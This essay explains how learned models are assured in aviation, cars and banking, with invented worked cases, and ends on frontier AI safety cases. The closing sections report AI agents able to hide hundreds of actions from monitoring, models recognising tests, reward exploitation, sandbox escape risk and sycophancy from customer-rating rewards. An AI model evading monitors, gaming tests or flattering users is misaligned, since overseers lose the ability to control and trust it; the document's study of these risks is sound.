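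Earlier in the year, METR assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, examining an argument instead of a model. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the February version and then a revised version that it received in March, before Anthropic had updated the public text. This review is closer to a bank's validation, because the reviewer reads the reasoning and can object to a step in it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also advises reviewers to analyse a developer's internal incidents and to ask whether training may have suppressed signs of worse misalignment. METR describes its evaluations with developers partly as pilots for such arrangements.

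Outside testers also face a technical problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of their November METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The law puts some pressure on developers that voluntary testing does not. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish reports on new frontier models and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not require them to use any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a conclusion such as "low" carries some legal weight. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models, takes effect in January 2027, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it, as FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選*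 (2026) reports. An enforcer can punish a developer for a false statement about risk only after someone has shown that it is false, which may require internal records that outside testers seldom see.

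## Learning assurance in aviation and cars

Aviation authorities can examine a developer's internal records before approving a product. They assess how engineers built an aircraft's software as well as how it performs, because no practical amount of testing could show that the most critical software is safe enough.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

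(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, engineers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. The chance of passing n trials is about e^(−pn), and setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. Showing a rate below one failure in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the required total rises to about 47,000.

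The usual target for a failure that would destroy a large airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years, and any change to the software would in principle restart the count. A million hours without a failure would show only that the rate is below three in a million, which is 3,000 times the target. Engineers have to get the rest of their confidence mainly from backup systems and from the way they develop the software.

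### Tracing code to requirements

The main standard for developing airborne software is DO-178C, called ED-12C in Europe. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

Many of these objectives concern the links between requirements, code and tests. For example, a conventional collision warning system that receives the positions of other aircraft by radio might be required to warn the pilot 30 seconds before the closest approach. Engineers break this into smaller requirements, such as calculating the closing speed and dividing the distance by it. A programmer writes code for each, and a tester writes tests. Reviewers then follow the links in both directions. They may find a requirement that no code implements,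 or code that serves no requirement and might do something nobody asked for.

Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a line, either a test is missing or the program doesn't need that line.

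Engineers can't trace each learned weight back to a requirement. A network that finds aircraft in camera images might have a million weights, one of them equal to 0.374. No requirement specifies that number, and nobody can assign it to one task, because it plays a part in recognising gliders and helicopters and in ignoring birds. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that structural coverage also loses its value, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Engineers can still trace, in the usual way, the code that multiplies the weights, but that code doesn't describe what an aircraft looks like.

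### A camera that looks for other aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed a replacement for the missing links with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements divided into parts down the left side and the parts, then the whole, tested up the right. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W, which adds a V for data and training. Its example is a Daedalean system that detects other aircraft with cameras. The figures below are invented for a system of that kind.

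The process starts with requirements. Suppose a pilot needs 30 seconds to react, and two light aircraft approach each other at a closing speed of 100 metres a second. The system then has to find the other aircraft when it is 3 kilometres away. If the camera spreads 60 degrees over 4,000 pixels, a 10-metre wingspan at that distance is about 13 pixels wide. The engineers can then require the network to find 95% of aircraft at least 13 pixels wide. The evidence from this step is a calculation that links the network's task to the hazard.

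A reviewer could dispute the 95%. The network is likely to miss a grey aircraft against a grey cloud in three images running, whereas if misses were independent, it would miss an aircraft three times running only once in 8,000 times. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues also warn developers to look at how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed.

The engineers next define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network has to work. It might cover daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, and certain heights, backgrounds, sun angles and types of aircraft. Dividing six such conditions into four bands each gives 4,096 combinations. The 3/p rule requires about 3,000 images without an error to show an error rate below 0.1%, so showing this for every combination would take about 12 million images. Developers therefore have to merge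 combinations and argue that the network will behave the same way across those they merge.

This step produces a written table of conditions, which reviewers use to check the data, the tests and the instructions to pilots. But the table can be incomplete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a new method of defining the domain to a collision avoidance network and produces a more detailed definition than others for the same use. If one of those less detailed tables omits a condition that matters, the data and the tests will probably omit it too.

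In data management, the developers collect images to fill the table, label them and divide them into training, validation and test sets. They should keep all images from a flight in the same set, because neighbouring images are almost identical. The evidence includes the number of images for each condition, their sources and the measured rate of labelling errors.

Before training, the developers choose their performance measures, the architectures to try, the rule for selecting the final model, and the training software and hardware. Cima and colleagues call this stage learning process management. A dated plan lets a reviewer check whether the developers changed the selection rule after seeing the results. Training then produces a log of every trial and a fixed set of weights. Reviewers can use the log to trace how the network was produced, but they cannot yet tell whether it works.

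Developers verify the trained model by running it on the test images. It might find 97% of aircraft overall but only 88% of those seen against the ground. Engineers pass such failures to the safety assessment and decide whether the tracking software or the pilot can make up for them. Cima and colleagues allow developers to try more than one model on the test set only under careful control, because the best score of several would overstate how well the chosen model performs. Verification produces evidence in the form of performance figures with margins of error and a list of known failures.

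### From the training computer to the aircraft

The computer on the aircraft is usually different from the one used for training, so the engineers have to convert the network. They might store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If 255 equal steps cover the range from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.374 becomes about 0.373. One such change hardly matters, but a million together could make the network miss a faint aircraft. The engineers record each conversion so that a reviewer can examine its effect.

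They then test the converted network on the aircraft's own computer. If the camera takes ten images a second, the network must process each one within a tenth of a second, even in the worst case. They measure time, memory and accuracy, ideally comparing the original and converted networks image by image. For banks and users of language models, the equivalent risk is that the developer tests one version of a model and puts a compressed one into service.

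An independent check of data and learning closes the lower part of the W. Reviewers confirm that no test images were used in training and that the data matches the requirements. They should produce a list of discrepancies and how the developers resolved them. This check depends heavily on judgement. Galibert and colleagues tried several methods for measuring whether data is complete and representative, and found that all gave fuzzy information that an expert had to interpret.

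Finally, engineers verify the whole system against its original requirements, partly by flying it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assessed the W-shaped process with Daedalean on a different system, which guides pilots towards runways. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system identified both runways from its training and new ones in flight. In service, such a system also needs a monitor to recognise images unlike those it was designed for, because a network tested only in daylight will still give an answer at night.

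### Why mathematical guarantees are often too loose

EASA also wants evidence that a network will perform as well on new data as it did in development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one objective in its guidance calls for a quantifiable generalisation bound. Such a bound limits how much worse a model can be on new data from the same source. A simple version applies to any model that training selects from M possible models:

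true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The penalty grows with M because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that fits the training data by luck.

A network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has 2^8,000 possible versions, so ln M is about 5,545. With 100,000 training images and a δ of 5%, its true error is at most 17 percentage points above its training error. For a network with a million weights, the formula gives a bound of 527 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to one percentage point for the larger network would take about 28 billion images.

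The bound is so loose because it allows for every setting of the weights, including those that memorise the training images. Training usually finds much better settings. Researchers have derived tighter bounds that take more account of the network or its training, but while Galibert and colleagues got precise bounds for moderately sized networks, their bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on such a measure may do worse on new data.

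A held-out test gives a tighter margin because the developers have already chosen the network, so M equals one. With 20,000 independent test images, the same formula gives a margin of 0.9 percentage points. Neither margin applies if the new images come from a different source. For example, the 0.9-point margin does not cover flights over snowy mountains if no flight in the data crossed them.

Formal verification gives a different kind of guarantee, a mathematical proof. For instance, software can sometimes prove that changing the brightness of a particular image by less than 2% would not make the network fail to detect the aircraft. Most such proofs cover only one input and small changes to it. Galibert and colleagues report some exceptions for systems with few input variables, where a proof can cover every possible combination of values.

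### Rules and approvals in 2026

Most of this process was still guidance or a draft late in 2026. EASA said its 2024 concept paper on machine learning offered usable objectives but was not yet definitive guidance. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, its first draft rules on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements.

The draft covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. That proposal had not appeared as of September either.

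In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a new version of the concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human user may be absent.

The planned industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing it as ED-324 with its US-based counterpart SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. They opened a draft for consultation in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, gave June 2026 as the publication target. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

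The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA will also exclude learned components at levels A and B initially, and will accept only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. A network that points out traffic to a pilot might qualify, but one that steers the aircraft away from it without the pilot probably would not.

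The FAA is handling learned models case by case. It approved a method for showing that a small Collins Aerospace network, which recommends a cruising altitude, complies with regulations. Collins documented the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The function is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the case offers little evidence about more dangerous uses.

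Certification has taken longer than developers hoped. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected its traffic detector to be certified by early 2025. At the Paris air show that year, Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. But EASA (2026), a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, lists guidance, draft rules and research among the agency's recent work and doesn't mention an approval. Aviation therefore has a detailed method of learning assurance but hardly any record of how it works in operation.

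### What the car standards cover

Car makers already sell vehicles with camera systems that use learned models. The standards they use divide hazards by cause. An emergency braking system that detects pedestrians can illustrate this division.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Examples include a memory fault that alters one of the network's weights so that the car stops detecting pedestrians, and a programming error that sends the brakes the wrong command. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. Grades closer to D require more rigorous development.

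ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because a function is not good enough for the situation or because a driver misuses it in a foreseeable way. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for triggering conditions like this one and try to reduce both the known dangerous scenarios and those nobody has thought of yet.

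ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and builds on two earlier safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, specify and manage its data, verify it, argue that it is safe enough and monitor it after release. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard.

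### The York argument pattern

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method that turns these activities into an argument. Each of its six stages produces evidence for a claim that later stages rely on.

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It stops in about 21 metres, so the engineers require the network to detect pedestrians before the car is within 25 metres of them.

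| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Finding pedestrians by 25 metres lets the car stop in time | Hazard analysis and stopping distances |
| Safety requirements | The network's requirements capture that task on the intended roads | Definitions of a pedestrian, a correct detection and the road conditions |
| Data management | The images represent those pedestrians and conditions | Counts by condition and checks of labels |
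| Model learning | The developers chose a suitable network and trained it properly | Reasons for the design, training log and development tests |
| Model verification | The network meets its requirements on data kept from the developers | Results for each condition |
| Deployment | The network still meets them inside the car | Tests on the car's computer and on the road |

The pattern makes it easier to find a weak step. For instance, if the engineers defined a pedestrian as a person on foot, the detector might miss people in wheelchairs even if the data, training and tests all satisfied the written requirements. A reviewer would have to challenge the claim in the second row, that the requirements capture the task.

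An argument in this form is a kind of assurance case, which can also include evidence from other sources. The committee writing ED-324 considered AMLAS, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, so the two industries have begun to share methods. AMLAS leaves developers to set the hardest numbers, such as how many images are enough and what error rate is acceptable.

### From a sound process to a sound product

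Someone who concludes that a model is sound because its developers followed such a process relies on several premises:

1. The required steps catch the errors that matter.
2. The developers carried out the steps competently and did not just produce the paperwork.
3. Any remaining errors are rare or mild enough for the intended use.
4. The product in service is the one that the process produced, and people use it within its domain.

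The first premise can fail even for conventional software. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a control system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. MCAS behaved as specified, but its designers had misjudged how quickly pilots would respond. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Tracing every line of code to a requirement would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong.

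There is also little direct evidence that process standards make products safer. Airliners have an excellent safety record, but they also have backup systems, trained crews and thorough accident investigations. Nearly all manufacturers follow the same standards, so there is no comparable group without them. In a 2007 report on dependable software, a committee of the US National Research Council complained that the lack of systematic reporting of software failures made it hard to measure whether such interventions work. There is even less evidence for learned components, because so few have been through the process.

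Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft of ED-324 focuses too much on development and too little on evaluating the finished system. The agency wants developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and coverage of the valid inputs, then show that the deployed system meets them. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford likewise says that engineers at Collins verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses.

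That approach suits the altitude network particularly well. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing, so engineers can run both on millions of inputs and compare the answers. No such algorithm exists for recognising aircraft in photographs, so testers have to compare an image-recognition network's answers with the labels on a set of images. They can trust that comparison only as far as they trust the process that produced the images and labels.

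Defenders of process standards can also point to faults that tests miss. Suppose the traffic detector finds 98% of aircraft by day but only 40% at dusk, and the developers collected no images at dusk. If 2% of encounters occur at dusk, the true detection rate is about 96.8%, but the measured rate will be about 98%. More test images from the same flights would make the measurement more precise without correcting this error. A reviewer who compared the data with the operating domain would see that dusk images were missing without running the network.

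The Tempe crash supports this reply. An analysis of where people cross roads could have revealed the missing case before anyone drove the car, and investigators listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. An extra year of testing on ordinary roads might not have found this kind of fault, though the crash is only one example.

Reviewers can learn more from process records by asking what each step found. A signed form stating that someone checked the labels would probably look the same whether the check was careful or careless. A record that a second person relabelled 2,000 images, found 60 errors and traced 50 of them to one contractor is much harder to produce without doing the work. It also lets the reviewer ask whether the developers corrected the contractor's other labels.

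The restriction to levels C and D makes the remaining uncertainty easier to accept. For a major failure on a large aircraft, the usual target is one in 100,000 flight hours, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. A thousand aircraft flying 300 hours each would reach that total in a year. Operating experience can therefore test the claim, whereas a claim of one failure in a billion hours would depend almost entirely on trust in the process and the backup systems.

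### Models with no bounded operating domain

Every step of the W refers back to a defined task and a defined set of conditions. A general-purpose language model has neither. Its developer cannot list the requests people will make, so there is no table for checking whether the training data is representative or the tests are complete. Even a very large test set would support a claim only about requests like those in it.

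Aviation guidance has also covered mainly supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer. Large language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans to publish its analysis of what ED-324 lacks for that technique in June 2027. Engineers assume that a camera network processes a test image like any other, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

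Several steps also work for models without a bounded domain. Before training, a developer can write down its measures and its rule for choosing a model. It can also keep test questions out of the training data, log every run, have someone independent check the records, and compare the model it evaluated with the compressed version it serves to customers. These steps would expose a contaminated test or a faulty conversion in a language model as easily as in a traffic detector.

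A company that uses the model can define its own domain. An airline might limit a language model to summarising English maintenance reports of up to ten pages, and block everything else. It could then collect representative reports, set an acceptable rate of omitted defects and test the whole product on reports from later months. But the airline would have no records of how the developer chose the training text or the rewards, so it could fill in little of the lower part of its W. It would also struggle to draw the domain's boundary, because two reports can have the same length, language and subject but differ in one abbreviation that the model misreads.

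Checking the output may be more practical than assuring the model. EASA suggests that tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If a language model drafts some of the code for the conventional collision warning, engineers can trace that code to the requirements and test it under DO-178C, as they would a colleague's. But EASA's exemption would not apply if the airline's mechanics relied on a model's summary of a report without reading the full report, because nobody would have checked the summary for omissions.

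## Combining incomplete evidence into an approval decision

At the end of a design review, someone has to approve the model, restrict its use or reject it, usually with evidence that is good in some places and missing in others. An assurance case sets out this evidence as an argument for a stated use, so that each gap appears next to the claim it weakens. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written such arguments about safety, called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The AMLAS pattern applies the same idea to learned components.

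### Claims, evidence and objections

An assurance case starts with a claim that names the model's use, such as "this model is accurate enough to decide personal loans for salaried applicants". It then divides that claim into smaller ones, for example that past borrowers resemble future applicants and that the bank will notice if conditions change. It places each piece of evidence under the claim it supports, and each known objection beside the claim it would defeat.

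The author can answer an objection with evidence, narrow the main claim until the objection no longer applies, or leave the objection open and withhold approval. Most restrictions on use come from narrowing the claim.

The main claim can be true only if all the smaller ones are, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If a validator is only 70% sure that past borrowers resemble future applicants, they can be at most 70% sure of the main claim, even with perfect evidence on everything else. A checklist doesn't show this limit if it records only that nine out of ten items are ticked.

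### When two reviews miss the same faults

Several pieces of evidence for one claim can make it much more secure, provided that they fail separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that two reviews each pass 40% of unsound models. If their misses are independent, the two together pass 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss exactly the same faults, they pass 40% together, and the second review has caught nothing. Between these extremes,

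share passed by both = q² + r·q(1 − q)

where q is the share that each review passes alone and r is the correlation between their verdicts on unsound models. With q = 0.4 and r = 0.5, both reviews pass 28%.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are unsound and that each review passes 95% of the sound ones. After one review, a model that passed has a 9.5% chance of being unsound (80 out of 840). A second, independent review cuts this to about 4% (32 out of 754). If the second review misses the same faults as the first and also wrongly rejects some sound models, the chance rises slightly, to 10% (80 out of 802), because the second review rejects only sound models.

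When several reviews miss the same fault, they usually miss it for the same reason. Suppose 30% of unsound models have a fault that nobody can find from the loan table, because it concerns people who never got a loan. A review of that table misses all of these models and, say, one in seven of the other unsound ones, so it misses 40% in total. A second review of the table reduces the share missed to about 31%, but further reviews of it can't reduce the share below 30%. A held-out test, a challenger model fitted to the same loans and a set of SHAP scores are all reviews of the same table. A small trial of lending to people the bank normally refuses might reveal more than all three together.

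A bank can estimate how often two reviews miss the same faulty models by running both on 50 models with deliberate faults. If each review passes 20 of them and their misses are independent, about 8 should pass both. If 18 pass both, the second review catches only 2 of the 20 that the first missed, so it is hardly worth its cost.

### A credit model built in-house

The figures in this case and the next are invented. A bank's developers have trained boosted trees on 50,000 past personal loans and want the model to decide every application. On 18,000 later loans, the trees have an AUC of 0.781, against 0.762 for the best readable model. With the trees, the bank could keep the same approval rate and lend to 60 fewer defaulters and 60 more borrowers who repay each year. That is worth about $330,000 a year if a default costs $5,000 and a wrong refusal costs $500.

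| Evidence | What it contributes | What stays unknown | Restriction that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A count of who is missing: the table has no recession, 40 self-employed borrowers, and few people with a recent bankruptcy, all picked by loan officers | How often those groups default, and how a recession would change the estimates | Officers decide on the self-employed and the recently bankrupt |
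| Objective | Log loss suits probabilities, and the costs imply a cut-off of 9% | Whether the cost ratio holds for large loans | No loans above $15,000 |
| Architecture and hyperparameters | Estimated risk cannot fall as missed payments rise, whatever the seed | How the model combines four or more inputs | The bank repeats its tests after each retraining |
| Readable challenger | The trees' lead is too large to be chance | Whether the lead would survive a recession | The challenger stays ready for use |
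| SHAP scores | Late payments matter most as a group. An early run exposed a column that staff filled in after default, and the developers removed it | Whether the model uses sensible inputs sensibly | Refusal letters give grouped reasons |
| Evidence from inside | Software can list every question the trees ask about an input, though methods for neural networks do not apply | Why training chose those questions | None |
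| Documents | Reasons for the inputs and a log of 200 trials | Trials that nobody logged | None |
| Process | The developers used the final test set once and stored the seed | Whether careful steps caught every serious fault | Only the tested version goes into service |

The validator tests all 210 pairs and 1,330 triples of the 21 inputs directly and finds nothing strange. Two objections remain.

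The first concerns people with a recent bankruptcy. The test score, the challenger and the SHAP scores all look reassuring, but none of them covers the applicants whom officers refused. The bank could lend to 200 of these applicants, chosen at random. If 40% defaulted, the bank would lose about $340,000 and learn the default rate to within about 7 percentage points. The bank decides this costs too much and leaves these decisions to the officers.

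The recession is harder to address because it could affect every applicant. The readable model learned from the same good years, so switching to it would not help by itself, though staff could see its curves and adjust them. The bank agrees in advance that if unemployment rises above its range in the data, the cut-off will fall from 9% to 6% and officers will check each approval. The lower cut-off would offset a rise of roughly 50% in every applicant's odds of default, but nobody knows whether a recession would raise them further.

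The developers had asked for a much broader approval, but the validator approves the trees only for salaried applicants with no recent bankruptcy who want $15,000 or less, and only while unemployment stays within the range in the data.

### A vendor's model that answers questions about fees

Another bank rents a language model to answer about 20,000 customer questions a month about fees. The bank can read the vendor's system card and send the model prompts, but it cannot see the parameters or the training records. In the first design, the bank puts its fee table in the prompt and the model writes the whole answer. In a test of 3,000 questions, the model gave a wrong amount in 12 answers. At that rate, 0.4%, about 80 answers a month would contain a wrong amount.

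| Evidence | What it contributes | What stays unknown | Restriction that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A public summary with broad sources and a latest date | Whether the model learned old fees, or other banks' fees | Amounts come only from the current fee table |
| Reward | The vendor admits to using customer ratings, a reason to expect agreement with mistaken users | How much weight the ratings had | Every test includes leading questions ("it's $25, isn't it?") |
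| Architecture | The whole fee table fits in one prompt | Nearly everything about how the model answers | None |
| Readable alternative | A lookup program that anyone can check | Whether the model chooses the right entry | The program inserts every amount |
| Explanations | The name of the chosen entry, which staff can check | Why the model chose it | Each answer shows the fee's name and conditions |
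| Evidence from inside | Nothing, because the vendor keeps the parameters | Whether the model behaves differently in tests | Staff check a sample of real conversations |
| Documents | A version number and general results on honesty | Accuracy on this bank's fees | Questions about published fees only |
| Process | The bank's own test records, but none from the vendor | How the vendor changes the model | Each new version must pass the bank's tests first |

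The design was changed because of the row on the readable alternative. The model now only identifies which fee a customer means, and an ordinary program looks up the amount and inserts it. In a second test of 3,000 questions, every amount matches its entry, but six answers use the wrong entry, such as the fee for a returned payment when the customer asked about a late one. At that rate, about 40 customers a month would get a wrong answer, though the answer would name the fee it describes.

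The bank considers having a second language model check each answer. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this kind of testing, called *LLM-as-a-judge*, among the methods in the OCC's framework. But two language models may misread "returned payment" in the same way. The lookup program can't make that mistake, but it can't detect it either, so the bank also has staff check a few hundred conversations a month.

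The bank approves the assistant to answer questions about published fees and sends disputes and refund requests to staff. The law firm Mayer Brown recommends similar limits in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), giving the example of a customer service agent that may answer account inquiries but not waive fees or accept liability. The bank also keeps every answer so that it can find and repay customers who acted on a wrong one. It knows far less about this model than the first bank knows about its trees, but it uses the model for a much less demanding task.

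### Explainability requirements scaled to risk

Supervisors have to decide how much missing evidence to accept from many banks at once. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed an answer in a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. The paper presents their own views, not the official position of either institution.

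They point out that existing rules demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because supervisors expect more evidence for riskier models and a lack of explainability raises a model's risk rating. Read strictly, such rules could exclude deep neural networks altogether, including some that would help banks manage risk. Rules for vendors' models differ widely. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat a vendor's model that it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose, which would rule out the fee assistant whatever restrictions were placed on it. Japan's supervisor accepts that validators may have to work from the best available information.

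Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would require more explanation for riskier uses. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with challengers on substantially different kinds of input. A supervisor could then waive part of the explainability standard if the model fell short of it only to a limited extent and performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. They give no figure for a limited shortfall or a significant improvement. The tree model might qualify with its lead of 0.019, but the bank measured that lead only in good years.

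For models that help set a bank's capital, the paper suggests allowing them only for certain exposures or applying a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the international capital rules, the existing floor stops a bank's own models from cutting its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from standard formulas. If the formulas give $100 million and the bank's models give $60 million, the bank must use $72.5 million. An illustrative floor of 85% would raise that to $85 million. Either floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, even if nobody knows why it does.

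Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about language models. They conclude that these models may be confined to low-risk activities because banks don't know how vendors trained them.

### Controls scaled to consequences and autonomy

The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 starts from what a system can do. (The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", as US agencies now do.) Explainability is only one of seven factors on which the framework's four illustrative tiers depend. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the others as decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity and provenance. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

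The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The second tier also includes "agent-initiated customer communications". The fee assistant only replies to customers, so it may belong in a lower tier, but the OCC specifically warns about invented statements on fees and rates. The tree model remains under SR 26-2.

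The OCC also doubts that a bank can validate a changing system once and rely on the result. Steptoe reports that a model update, a new prompt or a vendor's modification may change the system's behaviour, and that the same prompt can produce different outputs. If the fee assistant answers a particular question wrongly one time in 50, a tester who asks it once has a 2% chance of seeing the error and would need to ask about 150 times for a 95% chance. National Law Review adds that the OCC encourages banks to test whether similar prompts produce different behaviour, and asks whether vendors must give notice of material changes.

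Human review also has limits. One employee working 150 hours a month would have 27 seconds to review each of the assistant's 20,000 answers. The OCC cautions that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight.

The framework guides examiners and creates no requirements for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which attaches no fixed controls to its tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may still refer to the framework in coming examinations.

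### Whether restrictions assess soundness

A critic could object that limits and monitoring reduce the harm from an unsound model without showing whether the model is sound. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsound, in which case the bank would lose $2 million. The expected loss is $200,000. If the bank caps lending through the model so that it would lose at most $500,000, the expected loss falls to $50,000, but the chance that the model is unsound is still 10%. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because it finds a bad credit model only after people have borrowed. A bank that doesn't know where the model is faulty may also put the limit in the wrong place.

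The usual reply is that reviewers always approve a model for a particular use, such as a scorecard for certain kinds of lending, and that a narrower claim needs less evidence. This reply is a good one for restrictions that come from a known gap in the evidence. When officers keep the decisions on self-employed applicants, the bank removes cases that its data cannot support, so the evidence is stronger for the remaining cases than it was for all of them.

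The reply fails for a cap on total lending or an output floor, because the model still makes the same estimates for the same kinds of people. Such a measure may still be a good reason to approve a model, since the bank can afford the loss. The validation report should record it as a tolerance for loss, not as evidence that the model is sound. Otherwise a later reader may see a year of small losses and raise the cap, even though nobody has examined the design.

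### Safety cases before training continues

AI developers face a similar decision before their models have any users, because training itself can be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 29 September 2026, after one of its research models had gained limited internet access, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company admitting that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

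Some of the guidelines amount to design review. OpenAI recommends checking training data both by hand and with AI agents, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test. It also recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they stop. It advises hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. The other recommendations concern containment, live monitoring and records that nobody can alter.

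A bank can narrow its claim to the applicants it has evidence about. OpenAI can't list in advance what a model will be able to do by the end of a training run, so it mainly restricts the model's surroundings, for example by cutting off internet access. The resulting argument is largely that even a misaligned model could do little harm while it trains, which gives little support for releasing the model, and the guidelines exclude deployment both inside and outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company relies more on containment during training and more on the model's alignment later.

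OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one, but a highly capable model could make several fail. If it can find a flaw in its sandbox, it may also find one in the monitoring. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have used one weakness in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

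OpenAI used its own agents to test its defences, then resumed training on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz does not know whether the plan would be enough, but he thinks it would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. To judge whether it has, outsiders would need to read the safety cases and be free to dispute them, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report.
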